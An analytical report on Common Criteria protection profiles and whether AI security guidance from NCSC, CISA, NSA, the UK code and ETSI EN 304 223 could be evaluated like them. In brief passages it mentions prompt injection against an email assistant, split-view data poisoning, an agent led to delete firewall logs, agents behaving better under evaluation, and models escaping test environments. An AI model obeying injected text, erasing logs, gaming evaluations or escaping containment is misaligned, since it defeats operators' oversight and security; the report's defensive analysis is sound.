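# Baseline AI cybersecurity requirements and Common Criteria protection profiles

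## What a protection profile is and how products are evaluated against it

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for specifying the security of IT products and evaluating whether they provide it. Governments created it in the 1990s by merging separate American, Canadian and European schemes, mainly so that companies selling to defence and intelligence buyers would face one evaluation instead of several. Products evaluated under it typically include smart cards, firewalls, operating systems and databases. Within Common Criteria, a protection profile is a document that sets out reusable security requirements for one type of product, so that independent laboratories can evaluate any product of that type against them.

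Since 2023, governments and ETSI, a European standards body, have published baseline security requirements for AI systems, including the standard EN 304 223. A baseline is a minimum set of requirements meant for a wide range of systems. Such a document can describe good practice but give a laboratory nothing to test, so buyers have to rely on the supplier's claims. Protection profiles address that problem for other kinds of product, which makes them a natural standard for judging the AI documents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency, which issued joint guidance on AI security, are also among the copyright holders of Common Criteria (2022).

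That edition, the first major revision since 2017, has five parts. Part 1 defines the general model and vocabulary. Part 2 lists things a product might do for security, and Part 3 lists ways to gain confidence that it does them. Part 4 provides a framework for writing evaluation methods, and Part 5 contains ready-made packages of requirements. A companion volume, the Common Evaluation Methodology, describes the evaluator's baseline procedure. A newer edition of Part 1, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026. Its final draft, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), gives the main changes as revised terminology, tidier rules for packages and modules, and corrections, so the general model of 2022 still applies.

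### Profile, security target and product

A laboratory examines the target of evaluation, which is a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its manuals. Common Criteria allows the target to be a whole product, part of one, several products together, or a technology that can never become a product. Examples range from the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip to a local area network with all its terminals and servers. Nobody may present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

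Everything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment, which the laboratory does not evaluate. This includes third-party components for which no evaluation evidence is available. The developer must then state, as a condition of secure use, that the component works as intended. An application built around another company's AI model could easily fall into this category, leaving its most interesting component, the model, unevaluated. The standards community seems aware that the concept of a target of evaluation needs work. A March 2026 statement from the Common Criteria Users Forum, CCUF (2026), lists a preliminary ISO project on the target of evaluation for "emerging and existing technologies" and a new work item on extending the standard to AI functionality.

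Common Criteria defines a protection profile as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of target. Buyers or a community of experts write the profile. The developer of a specific product then writes a security target, which claims conformance to the profile, fills in whatever the profile left open, and describes how the product meets each requirement. For example, a profile for application software might allow a choice of encryption protocols from a list, and the security target has to name the one the application uses.

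The main benefit of a protection profile is that buyers can compare products evaluated against it. A developer can also write a security target that isn't based on a profile, and the laboratory can still reach a verdict. But two firewalls evaluated this way may have met quite different requirements, so a buyer will struggle to compare them.

These documents rest on a distinction between sufficient and correct security controls. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed, and correct if they actually work as claimed. The evaluator judges sufficiency by reading the argument for it in the security target. To judge correctness, the evaluator has to examine the product by testing it, studying its design, and perhaps inspecting the place where the developer builds it.

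### The parts of a profile

A profile begins with the product type. The running example here is the *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American evaluation scheme. It is version 2.0 of a document first issued in 2014. It covers application software on any kind of platform, including office suites, PDF readers, phone apps and programs in a cloud container, which is about as broad as a product type can be. The profile covers anything in the application's installation package, even a kernel driver, but excludes the operating system kernel and the firmware and drivers that come with the platform.

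The security problem definition comes next and has up to three parts. The first is threats, each of which consists of a threat agent performing an adverse action on an asset. A paid expert hacker copying confidential files from a company network is a threat in this sense, but "hacking" alone is not, because it doesn't specify all three elements. NIAP's profile lists four threats: an attacker on the network who interferes with the application's communications, one on the network who listens to them, one who acts through unprivileged software on the same machine, and one who tries to reach sensitive stored data. The second part is organisational security policies, which are rules imposed from outside, such as a law requiring government products to follow a national password standard. NIAP's profile has no such policies.

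The third ingredient, assumptions, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. An assumption is a statement about the operational environment that the evaluator takes as true and does not test. NIAP assumes a trustworthy computing platform with a reliable clock, a user who is not wilfully negligent or hostile, and an administrator who is not careless. Assumptions may not cover the product itself, since the evaluation exists to check claims about it. Even so, they can exclude many real-world conditions from the evaluation. Versions of Microsoft Windows were certified on the assumption that every other system they communicated with was under the same management and the same security policy, which is true of few computers on the internet.

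Common Criteria treats the security problem definition as axiomatic and leaves its derivation out of scope. The standard notes, however, that the usefulness of an evaluation's results depends strongly on the quality of this definition. An evaluation can therefore be done correctly but address the wrong security problem.

The security objectives come next and describe the intended solution in ordinary language. Some apply to the product and others to its environment. In the standard's example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information in transit between A and B, and the matching objective is that the product shall keep all information sent between them confidential.

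The security functional requirements then restate the product's objectives in the standardised language of Part 2. This forces authors to be precise, because natural language hides gaps, and lets readers compare documents by different authors. Part 2's components are templates. An author can fill in a parameter (assignment), choose from a list (selection), use the same component more than once (iteration) or add detail (refinement). An author who uses a component must normally include the others it depends on, or explain the omission. If the catalogue has no suitable component, authors may define an extended component in the same form. The requirements in a profile must not depend on any particular technical solution.

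Security assurance requirements specify what evidence the developer must provide and what the evaluator must do with it. Common Criteria states explicitly that these requirements do nothing to counter the threats. The objectives and functional requirements address the security problem, while the assurance requirements cover only whether the product meets its security target.

A rationale connects the parts of this chain. It must trace every objective back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and every threat, policy or assumption to at least one objective that addresses it, which exposes spurious requirements and uncovered threats. It must also argue that achieving the objectives would deal with the threat. In practice this argument can be thin. NIAP gives one sentence for each pairing of a threat with a requirement, and some sentences do little more than restate the requirement.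 For instance, NIAP lists the use of documented programming interfaces as an answer to network eavesdropping without explaining how it would hinder an eavesdropper.

The conformance statement sets how closely a security target must follow the profile. Common Criteria defines three types of conformance. Under strict conformance, the security target contains everything in the profile and may contain more. Under demonstrable conformance, it may solve the same security problem in a different way, as long as the solution is equivalent or more restrictive. Under exact conformance, it contains everything the profile requires and may add only what the profile permits.

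### One requirement from threat to test

Default passwords show how the parts of a protection profile work together. Suppose a vendor ships an application with a factory-set administrator password. Anyone who knows the password can log in over the network, and a malicious program on the same machine can also use it to log in. NIAP lists these as two of its four threats, T.NETWORK_ATTACK and T.LOCAL_ATTACK.

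In the full model, an objective would come next, perhaps that the application shall not be usable with factory credentials. NIAP's profile sets objectives only for the operational environment, not for the product. It uses what Common Criteria calls a direct rationale, which maps threats straight to functional requirements. Both threats therefore map to the requirement FMT_CFG_EXT.1, "Secure by Default Configuration". FMT is the class for security management, CFG is the family, and EXT marks an extended component that the profile itself defines.

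A developer can meet the requirement in three ways. The application can use no credentials, or it can use credentials that the platform provides. If it has its own credentials, it must offer only enough functionality to set new ones while it has default credentials or none. A note defines default credentials as those that installation loads automatically, without user interaction, so a key that the application generates at random during installation does not count.

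After the requirement come its evaluation activities, the specific steps by which an evaluator decides whether the product meets it. The evaluator first reads the developer's summary in the security target, to see whether the application has credentials of its own and how it restricts use until someone replaces the defaults. The user guidance must explain how to replace them. If default credentials exist, three tests follow:

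1. Install and run the application without setting new credentials, and confirm that only the functions needed to set them are available.
2. Try to clear all credentials, and confirm the same.
3. Set new credentials, and confirm that the old ones no longer give access.

Each test has a yes-or-no result, and two laboratories testing the same application should reach the same one. A general instruction such as "avoid insecure defaults" doesn't provide that consistency. The tests are narrow, though, and none of them checks whether the new password is strong.

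A second element of the same requirement is vaguer. The application's files must by default have permissions that protect them from modification by ordinary users, and the evaluator must confirm that the permissions are "adequate". Evaluators could disagree about what is adequate, so NIAP removes most of the discretion by giving instructions for each platform. On Linux, the evaluator runs `find -L . -perm /002` in the application's data directories to list files that anyone can write to, and the list should be empty. For one class of Windows application, the evaluator considers the requirement met without a test because the operating system confines such applications to a sandbox.

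This precision limits how widely the activities apply. The profile's requirements may apply to software on every platform, but it has platform-specific activities for checking them on only six operating systems: Android, Windows, Apple's mobile systems, Linux, Solaris and macOS. A vendor on any other platform has to propose activities to NIAP, which accepts them, rejects them or develops its own with the technical community.

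### Exact conformance and the choices it leaves

NIAP requires exact conformance, which stops a developer from claiming security beyond what the profile requires. *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), introduced this rule before the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria included it, and explains the reasoning. Countries that recognise each other's certificates had agreed to rely on collaborative protection profiles, which international technical communities write together. They intended a certificate that claims such a profile to cover only the requirements in the profile and its supporting documents. Exact conformance excludes any functional requirement that the community has not agreed on. An added requirement might be worthwhile, but there would be no agreed method for testing it, and certificates would no longer all mean the same thing.

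Products of the same type still differ, so a profile has to specify the variations it permits. One way to do this is through optional requirements, which CCDB divides into two kinds. Developers can choose whether to include an elective requirement, but they must include a conditional requirement if the product has the feature it applies to.

The other device is the selection-based requirement, which becomes compulsory when the developer makes a particular choice elsewhere in the security target. CCDB introduced these requirements because packing every consequence of a choice into the original requirement made it unreadable. NIAP's requirement on data in transit, FTP_DIT_EXT.1, is an example. An application may transmit no data, encrypt what it transmits, or call on the platform to encrypt it. If the developer selects "not transmit any data", the evaluator only has to exercise the application's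 functions and watch the network for connections. If the application does its own encryption, a tree of further requirements applies, covering key establishment, hashing, signatures and the encryption algorithm, each with its own tests. For one common mode of the AES cipher, the evaluator puts 100 sets of inputs through 1,000 iterations of encryption each and compares the final results with those of a known good implementation.

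Some choices in the tree also add requirements from other documents. If the protocol is TLS, which protects ordinary web traffic, the security target must include requirements from a separate functional package for TLS. A package is a named set of requirements that many profiles can reuse, so evaluators can apply the same TLS tests to a browser and a file server, for example. If the protocol is IPsec, the developer must include a module for virtual private network clients. A module adds requirements for a particular technology to one or more base profiles and cannot be used alone. The combination of profiles and modules that a product claims is called a configuration.

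Part 1 shows how this reduces duplication with an example of two base profiles, one for operating systems and one for mobile devices, and two modules, one for Bluetooth and one for wireless networks. Each base profile can be combined with either module or both, so four documents yield six configurations. Writing the six separately would mean including the Bluetooth requirements in four of them and keeping those copies consistent.

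### Laboratories, schemes and technical communities

Besides the developer, the system involves three kinds of organisation. Technical communities, made up of buyers, developers, evaluators and academics, write the profiles and the evaluation activities. Laboratories evaluate the products. National schemes set the rules, monitor the quality of the laboratories' work and issue certificates.

Under NIAP's profile, once the scheme has approved the security target for evaluation, the laboratory obtains the product, the supporting equipment and the manuals. It carries out the general steps of the Common Evaluation Methodology and the specific activities in the profile. It also writes a test plan, which must justify leaving out any platform that the developer claims. Merely asserting that the platforms do not differ is not enough. The test report is cumulative, so if the product fails a test and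 then passes after the developer fixes it, the report must show both results. The laboratory then submits its overall verdict and the reasons for it to the scheme.

Five countries signed an arrangement in 1998 to recognise certificates across borders, and a larger group revised it in 2014. It covers evaluations against collaborative protection profiles and evaluations at the lower assurance levels. A country can participate without running a national certification service, as the UK has done since 2019, accepting certificates but not issuing them.

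### What an assurance level records

Vendors often advertise a product's evaluation assurance level (EAL), such as "EAL 4". Each EAL is a predefined package of assurance requirements on a fixed seven-level scale. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) contains these packages, along with others for evaluating protection profiles themselves. Higher levels require more design evidence, more testing and more scrutiny of how the developer works.

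The assurance level indicates how deeply a laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. Because assurance requirements do not counter threats, the level does not indicate which threats the developer chose, which functions the product has or which assumptions the evaluator took as given. A product with a few modest claims can earn a high level if the laboratory examined those claims thoroughly.

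Deep examination can also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers found a flaw, known as ROCA, in how certain certified smart-card products generated cryptographic keys. According to its security target, the evaluated product generated keys with a standard algorithm, but it used the manufacturer's own unpublished algorithm. The laboratory had approved it, and the certification bodies did not revoke the certificates after the flaw became public.

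Some schemes have moved away from levels towards profiles with tailored activities. NIAP's profile lists individual assurance components, each the lowest-numbered in its family, instead of requiring a named level. It explains that the evaluator does not look closely at the vendor's development process. The evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses in the product and in similar ones, then runs penetration tests to see whether the product resists an attacker with "Basic" attack potential. The standard uses this term for limited expertise, resources and motivation. It is less clear what such a rating would mean for an attack on a machine-learning model, and CCUF lists a separate ISO project on applying attack potential to deep learning.

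Common Criteria has no criteria, at any level, for administrative measures that are not directly related to a product's security functions, and ISO kept that exclusion in the final draft of the new edition. Staff vetting, training and site procedures can add a great deal to security, as the standard acknowledges, but a buyer has to check them by other means. A baseline made up largely of duties on organisations would therefore fit only partly into a protection profile.

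### Six tests for a baseline document

A document can serve the same purpose as a protection profile without using the vocabulary or layout of Common Criteria, but it has to pass six tests.

1. **A defined product type.** A reader can tell whether a given product falls under the document, and which of its components lie inside the boundary.
2. **A stated security problem.** The document names the threats, with agent, action and asset, and the assumptions about the environment. A list of attack names falls short, because without assumptions nobody can tell a failure of the product from a failure of its surroundings.
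3. **Requirements that allow a verdict.** Two competent evaluators with the same product and the same evidence would both pass it or both fail it. Words like "appropriate" are tolerable only if something else in the document pins them down.
4. **A rationale.** Each requirement leads back to part of the security problem, and no threat lacks a requirement. A direct link is enough; separate objectives are not essential.
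5. **A conformance rule.** A supplier knows what it must claim, what it may leave out and whether it may add anything.
6. **A shared evaluation method.** The steps for checking each requirement exist in writing, and every laboratory uses the same ones.

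## The NCSC and NSA joint guidance of 2023 and 2024

National security agencies issued two pieces of joint guidance before the UK code of practice and the European standard. The UK NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* followed in April 2024 and expands the parts of the guidelines on deployment and operation. The agencies wrote both documents as advice, not to pass the six tests for a protection profile. The tests are still worth applying because later documents draw on this guidance. For instance, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 guidelines.

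| | UK NCSC and CISA, 2023 | NSA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 23 organisations from 18 countries | Seven agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand |
| Intended readers | Providers: those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and release it under their own name | Organisations that run AI systems built by someone else |
| Systems covered | All machine learning, but not rule-based AI | Machine learning on the deployer's premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat, high-value settings |
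| Structure | Design; development; deployment; operation and maintenance | Deployment environment; continuous protection of the AI system; operation and maintenance |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government. The agencies offer both documents "as is". NSA also prohibits using its guidance for advertising or product endorsement, whereas suppliers obtain Common Criteria certificates largely to show them to buyers. A buyer can still make parts of the advice binding by writing them into a contract.

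### The 2023 guidelines for builders

The guidelines consist of 17 recommendations, each with its own heading and at most a few paragraphs long. They are worded as if the provider already follows them, as in "You know where your assets reside". Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The guidelines don't make this distinction, so a provider short of money or time gets little help in deciding which of the 17 to do first.

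The UK NCSC and CISA guidelines place most of the responsibility on component suppliers, because customers rarely have the access or expertise to judge a component's risks. A supplier that cannot remove a risk should tell customers what they are accepting and how to use the component securely. A Common Criteria evaluation of an application built on another company's model could leave the model unexamined, but under the guidelines the application's developer would at least have the supplier's account of the model's limits.

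At the design stage, the provider considers whether the task needs AI and works out what could happen if an AI component failed or an attacker took it over. It treats imported models as untrusted code, since a model weights file can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. During development, the provider records where training data came from and how the model might fail, and makes sure it can restore a known good version.

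For deployment, the guidance recommends access controls, incident plans and a security evaluation before release. Once the system is running, the provider should log inputs and watch for sudden or gradual changes in the system's behaviour. It should also treat major updates as new versions, because a change to the data, the model or even a prompt can alter what the system does. This is sensible engineering, but it would complicate certification, because a certificate covers the version that the laboratory examined and AI suppliers change their models often.

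### The 2024 guidance for deployers

NSA (2024) said the guidance was intended for owners of national security systems and companies in the defence industry. Governments created Common Criteria for much the same buyers.

An organisation that buys an AI system has little control over how the developer trained the model, so most of the advice concerns the environment the system runs in. The NSA tells deployers to obtain a threat model from the developer, run the model inside a hardened container or virtual machine, and require login methods that resist phishing. They should inspect an imported model in a separate zone before it reaches the main network. They should also be able to return to the last good version and, in a major incident, cut all inbound connections to the model. Outside experts should try to break into the system before it goes live.

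Many of these recommendations carry a code from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and the US standards agency NIST recommend to every organisation. Phishing-resistant login, for example, is 2.H. Somewhat like the catalogue in Part 2 of Common Criteria, the codes let a reader look up the details of a short instruction. The advice on testing a modified model or inspecting an imported one has no code, although a deployer new to AI would need the most help with these tasks.

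Nearly everything in the 2024 guidance concerns what Common Criteria calls the operational environment. A protection profile for an AI product would probably list many of NSA's practices as assumptions, for example that only authorised administrators can reach the host machine. Someone other than the evaluation laboratory would then have to check them at each site.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. NSA calls them "the essence of the AI system" because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training.

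The UK NCSC and CISA say an attacker can take a model's weights directly or reconstruct its abilities by sending it many queries. Against direct theft, they recommend access controls and "standard cyber security best practices", without saying which. Against reconstruction, they recommend controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information. They also recommend that providers publish cryptographic hashes or signatures of the model files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. It lets a customer check whether someone has altered the weights, but it doesn't prevent copying.

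The 2024 guidance is more specific. Only a small set of privileged users should have access to the weights, and no one should be able to use that access alone. Deployers should encrypt the weights in storage and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for cryptographic keys. They should switch off hardware communication features they don't need and guard against attacks that read secrets from a machine's physical emissions. NSA also recommends isolating the weights, for example in a protected vault, a separate restricted network zone or a hardware security module. The last option looks impractical for large models, because such modules hold tiny keys and the weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

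### What an evaluator would need

Suppose a laboratory had to give a pass or fail verdict on three recommendations from each document.

The recommendation to publish hashes is the closest to being ready. An evaluator could recompute the hash of each model file and compare it with the published value. The laboratory would need a list of the files that count as part of the model, a list of acceptable hash algorithms, and a rule on where the provider publishes the values. The rule is needed because an attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash will go unnoticed. The laboratory could also alter one byte of the weights and check whether the customer's system refuses to load them, but that would test the customer's system rather than the provider's.

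The UK NCSC and CISA also want "appropriate restrictions" on the actions that an AI component can trigger. A profile could handle the vagueness of "appropriate" by leaving a blank for the developer to fill in. The developer of an email assistant might declare that it can draft messages but never send them. The evaluator could then give the assistant an incoming email that contains an instruction to send a message, and check that nothing goes out. If ordinary software blocks the action, the result should be the same every time. If only the model's training prevents it, the model might refuse ten times and comply on the eleventh, so the evaluator would also need a set number of attempts and a permitted failure rate.

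It is even harder to judge whether a developer has followed the advice to release a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. An evaluator can confirm that a red team did its work and wrote a report, but judging whether the work was effective requires considering which attacks the team tried, how much skill and time it had, and how many successful attacks are too many. The attack-potential scale in Common Criteria would help, but ISO is still working on adapting it to deep learning.

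Under the 2024 guidance, no one person should be able to access the weights alone. In a basic test of this rule, one administrator would try to copy the weights without a second person's approval, and the system would pass if the attempt failed. But the evaluator would need to know what counts as access, because an administrator who can't open the file might still be able to copy last night's backup or a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. The result would also apply to only one installation, so another customer running the same product would need a separate evaluation.

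Encryption of stored weights is the easiest of NSA's three measures to turn into a requirement. NSA doesn't specify an algorithm or a grade of hardware security module. If a requirement specified both, a laboratory could check them with the kind of cryptographic tests already in NIAP's profile. These tests would cover the weights only in storage, because the system normally has to decrypt them to run the model.

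NSA's third recommendation is that a model's interface should return only the data the task requires. An image classifier, for example, can return a single label or a probability for every possible label, and the probabilities are more useful to an attacker. The evaluator would need a precise statement of the task to decide what data is necessary.

NSA lists this recommendation under protecting model weights, but says that it hinders "model inversion". NSA's successor document, *AI Data Security* (2025), defines model inversion as working out details of the training data from a model's outputs. By that definition, the recommendation protects training data rather than the weights named in the heading. It may well help protect both, since sparse outputs also reveal less to someone trying to copy the model through queries. In a protection profile, NSA would have had to state in the rationale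 which threat it meant.

### Why sound advice can be impossible to evaluate

A requirement states a condition that a system either meets or fails, and failure has a consequence, such as the refusal of a certificate. Advice is meant to improve the reader's decisions. It is sound if people who follow it tend to end up with more secure systems, and evaluable if two outsiders would agree on whether someone had followed it. Advice can easily have only one of these properties.

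One of the best recommendations in the 2023 guidelines is that providers should be confident that AI is the right tool for the task. A system without a language model is not vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. But a laboratory cannot test a provider's confidence. It could ask for a written justification, but a provider could write one without being confident. By contrast, a rule that every model file must have a hash would be easy to check, but nearly worthless if no customer compared the values.

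The agencies give two reasons for leaving room for judgement. The first is that attackers and their methods differ between systems, so the agencies warn in both documents that "not all of the guidelines will be directly applicable" to every organisation. For example, a small firm calling a chatbot through someone else's interface needs different protections from a defence contractor running a model on secret data. The second reason is that the field changes quickly. NSA expects best practices to change with it, and evaluators using a detailed test written in 2024 might have been checking for the wrong attacks by 2026.

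Diplomacy probably played a part too, because a large group can agree more easily that access controls should be appropriate than on which controls are appropriate. The UK NCSC described the 2023 guidelines as a "global, multi-stakeholder effort", and 23 organisations had to put their names to a single text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

These reasons justify only some of the vagueness. Nobody knew in 2023 how to specify an adequate red-team exercise for a language model, and the agencies were right not to pretend they did. But good hash algorithms had been standard for many years, and the agencies could easily have named a few. The flexibility also makes the guidelines less useful to buyers, who learn almost nothing definite about a product from a supplier's claim to follow them, even when the claim is sincere.

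### Successor guidance in 2025 and 2026

The data security sheet that NSA and five partner agencies published in May 2025 is much more precise than the earlier guidance. Its ten general practices cover the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. Several cite standards that a laboratory could use, including AES-256 for encryption, FIPS 140-3 for the cryptographic modules in storage devices, and a NIST guideline for wiping drives.

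The most useful addition is a set of worked attacks, including one called split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. An attacker can buy the domains and change what the addresses deliver. According to NSA, gaining enough control to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. To defend against this, the dataset's curator publishes a hash of every item, and anyone downloading the data discards items that don't match. This is nearly a requirement already, since it has a threat, a countermeasure and an obvious test, which is to change one item and see whether the downloader rejects it.

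The defence doesn't work for data that a developer crawls from the open web, because there is no trusted original to hash. For the wider problem of filtering bad data out of training sets, NSA concedes that it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods" and relies on suppliers' assurances. It says customers should strongly consider asking for a formal certification that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. This assurance is weak because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly give it, and NSA treats evidence such as test results as ideal but not required.

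In May 2026 the agencies turned to AI agents, which use tools and take actions without continuous human supervision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It labels each set of practices as mainly for developers, vendors or operators. The earlier guidance had split its advice for these audiences across separate documents.

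Some of its scenarios come close to the form of a Common Criteria threat, with an attacker, an action and an asset. In one, a company gives an agent broad access to its devices to install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Elsewhere the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. An evaluator could send the insider's request from an ordinary account and check that the logs survive. However, the recommended practices don't refer back to the scenarios, so the reader has to connect the two.

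The agencies are pessimistic about testing in general because results can change with small differences in wording, an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and some agents behave better during evaluation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre concludes that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That conclusion seems too strong for controls outside the model. For example, ordinary access controls determine whether an agent's account can write to a log file, regardless of how the agent behaves.

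This guidance is also voluntary, but *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, predicts that companies will increasingly be expected to comply. It advises them to keep records of how they reduce risks. Expectations can rise in this way without the guidance becoming any clearer about what counts as following it.

More guidance came after several companies' models escaped from test environments over the summer. In August the UK's NCSC issued interim advice on agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model, and recommends blocking network connections by default where possible. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness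 and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The American agencies also encourage developers to let independent external auditors assess their controls, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

The 2023 and 2024 documents remain in use alongside these additions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists both as further reading, together with the UK code and EN 304 223.

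## The UK code of practice and the European standard based on it

In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice that would separate requirements from recommendations, which the joint guidance from the NCSC, the NSA and their partners doesn't do. DSIT planned to use the code as the basis for an international standard at ETSI. ETSI published the standard in December 2025 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its provisions are almost word for word those of the UK code, so British officials settled most of its content while working through the responses to a consultation.

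| Document | Date | Who approved it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft code | May 2024 | DSIT | Proposal for comment |
| UK code of practice | 31 January 2025 | UK government | Voluntary |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | ETSI's technical committee on securing AI | Voluntary, with no duties for national standards bodies |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 8 December 2025 | National standards organisations, by vote | Voluntary for companies, but national standards bodies have to adopt it |

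### The 2024 consultation

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Of the 72 respondents who said where their organisation was headquartered, 54% named the UK, 26% North America, 11% Asia and 7% the rest of Europe. The 7% is about five organisations, which is very few for a text that became a European Standard. But some responses came from trade bodies with members in several countries, and other European countries had a formal say when ETSI put the standard to a vote in 2025.

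Of the 116 respondents who gave a view on the plan for a code followed by a standard, 80% agreed with it and 11% opposed it. Opponents mainly objected either that the world didn't need another standard or that the government should make the requirements mandatory straight away. Each objection may have come from as few as five people, because only 32 people explained their answers and the government called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of those commenting raised it.

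The most important question for anyone hoping to evaluate products against the code was whether it contained enough detail. Of 107 respondents, 45% thought it did, 32% thought it didn't, and 23% didn't know. Even among those who were satisfied, the most common comment was a request for more detail, such as sub-provisions or guidance on implementation. The UK government incorrectly called the 45% a "majority" and cited this support as a reason not to add sub-provisions, though it did add a few. Its other reason was that it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from the IT company Kainos. Much of the detail that could have made the requirements more precise therefore went into a document that nobody has to follow, even to claim compliance with the code.

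Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the requirements to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. Several worried about finding staff with the right skills. The government replied that it believed good security costs less than a successful attack, but gave no figures.

A few respondents asked for a certification scheme so that companies could prove they followed the code. Laboratories and certificates provide this kind of proof under Common Criteria. The government said it was talking to the assurance and certification sector about contributing to the future standard, but didn't commit to a scheme. It also declined to make the code mandatory, citing support for its voluntary approach. At the time, it was planning separate, binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI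 models.

### What changed after the consultation

Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the 12 principles in the draft, so most of the argument was about wording. The government made some provisions stronger and others weaker:

- **Hashes of model components.** Publishing them went from a recommendation to a requirement.
- **Guidance for users.** Operators now have to provide it, including an account of the system's limitations and likely failures. The draft only recommended this.
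- **Recovery.** The ability to restore a known good state went from a requirement to a recommendation.
- **Security testing.** Some respondents found the draft too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The government cut four provisions to two. Operators have to test a system before deployment, and developers and operators should use independent testers.

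The retreat on red teaming is understandable, since the 2023 guidelines also failed to define an adequate exercise. But the code sets no minimum scope for the testing it does require, so an operator could run one trivial test and argue that it had complied.

The government said in its response that it had changed the provision on continuous monitoring of infrastructure from a "should" to a "shall", but the change seems to have been lost. The published code has "should", and ETSI copied it. The response also mentions a provision 7.5, although the published code stops at 7.4, so officials were probably working from different drafts. If so, continuous monitoring is not compulsory for anyone who claims to meet the European Standard because of a clerical error.

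Half of the 100 people who answered a question about omissions thought the code should contain more provisions. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, which the government rejected as outside the scope of cyber security. But it accepted a suggestion about the end of a system's life and wrote a thirteenth principle on the disposal of data and models. It also removed a requirement that overlapped with data protection law.

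### Thirteen principles in five phases

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and the ETSI documents have the same structure, with thirteen principles grouped into five phases of a system's life and two to nine numbered provisions under each principle. The table shows how the 72 provisions of the European Standard divide between requirements and recommendations.

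| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing "shall" | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 | 1 |
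| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **72** | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 49 provisions with a "shall" also contain a "should". For example, an organisation working with an external provider shall carry out due diligence, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. An assessor would have to split such a provision in two before giving a verdict, because failing the "should" part doesn't amount to failing the requirement.

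Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. Operators must log system and user actions, but analysing the logs to detect attacks is only recommended, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. This balance seems wrong for AI systems, whose behaviour can shift after release as their data changes.

The phases are a loose guide to when each duty applies. Incident and disaster recovery plans come under development, although organisations need them mostly once a system is running. The operator's tests before deployment also come under development. The UK government acknowledged that international frameworks have no consistent view of the AI life cycle and presented the five phases to help readers. ETSI then mapped them to the stages in an ISO standard on AI terminology, which treats design and development as a single stage.

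### Who has to do what

The UK code addresses both the builders and the operators of AI systems, and divides the people and organisations involved into five groups:

- **Developers** create or adapt an AI model or system. The government added "adapt" after the consultation to reflect how people work with open-source models.
- **System operators** deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, or do so for another organisation under contract.
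- **Data custodians** control permissions for the data that a system uses, look after its integrity, or set the policies for its use. The draft called them "data controllers", but that term already has a specific meaning in data protection law.
- **End-users** are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- **Affected entities** are people and technologies that the system affects indirectly. Respondents had pointed out that "end-user" didn't cover them.

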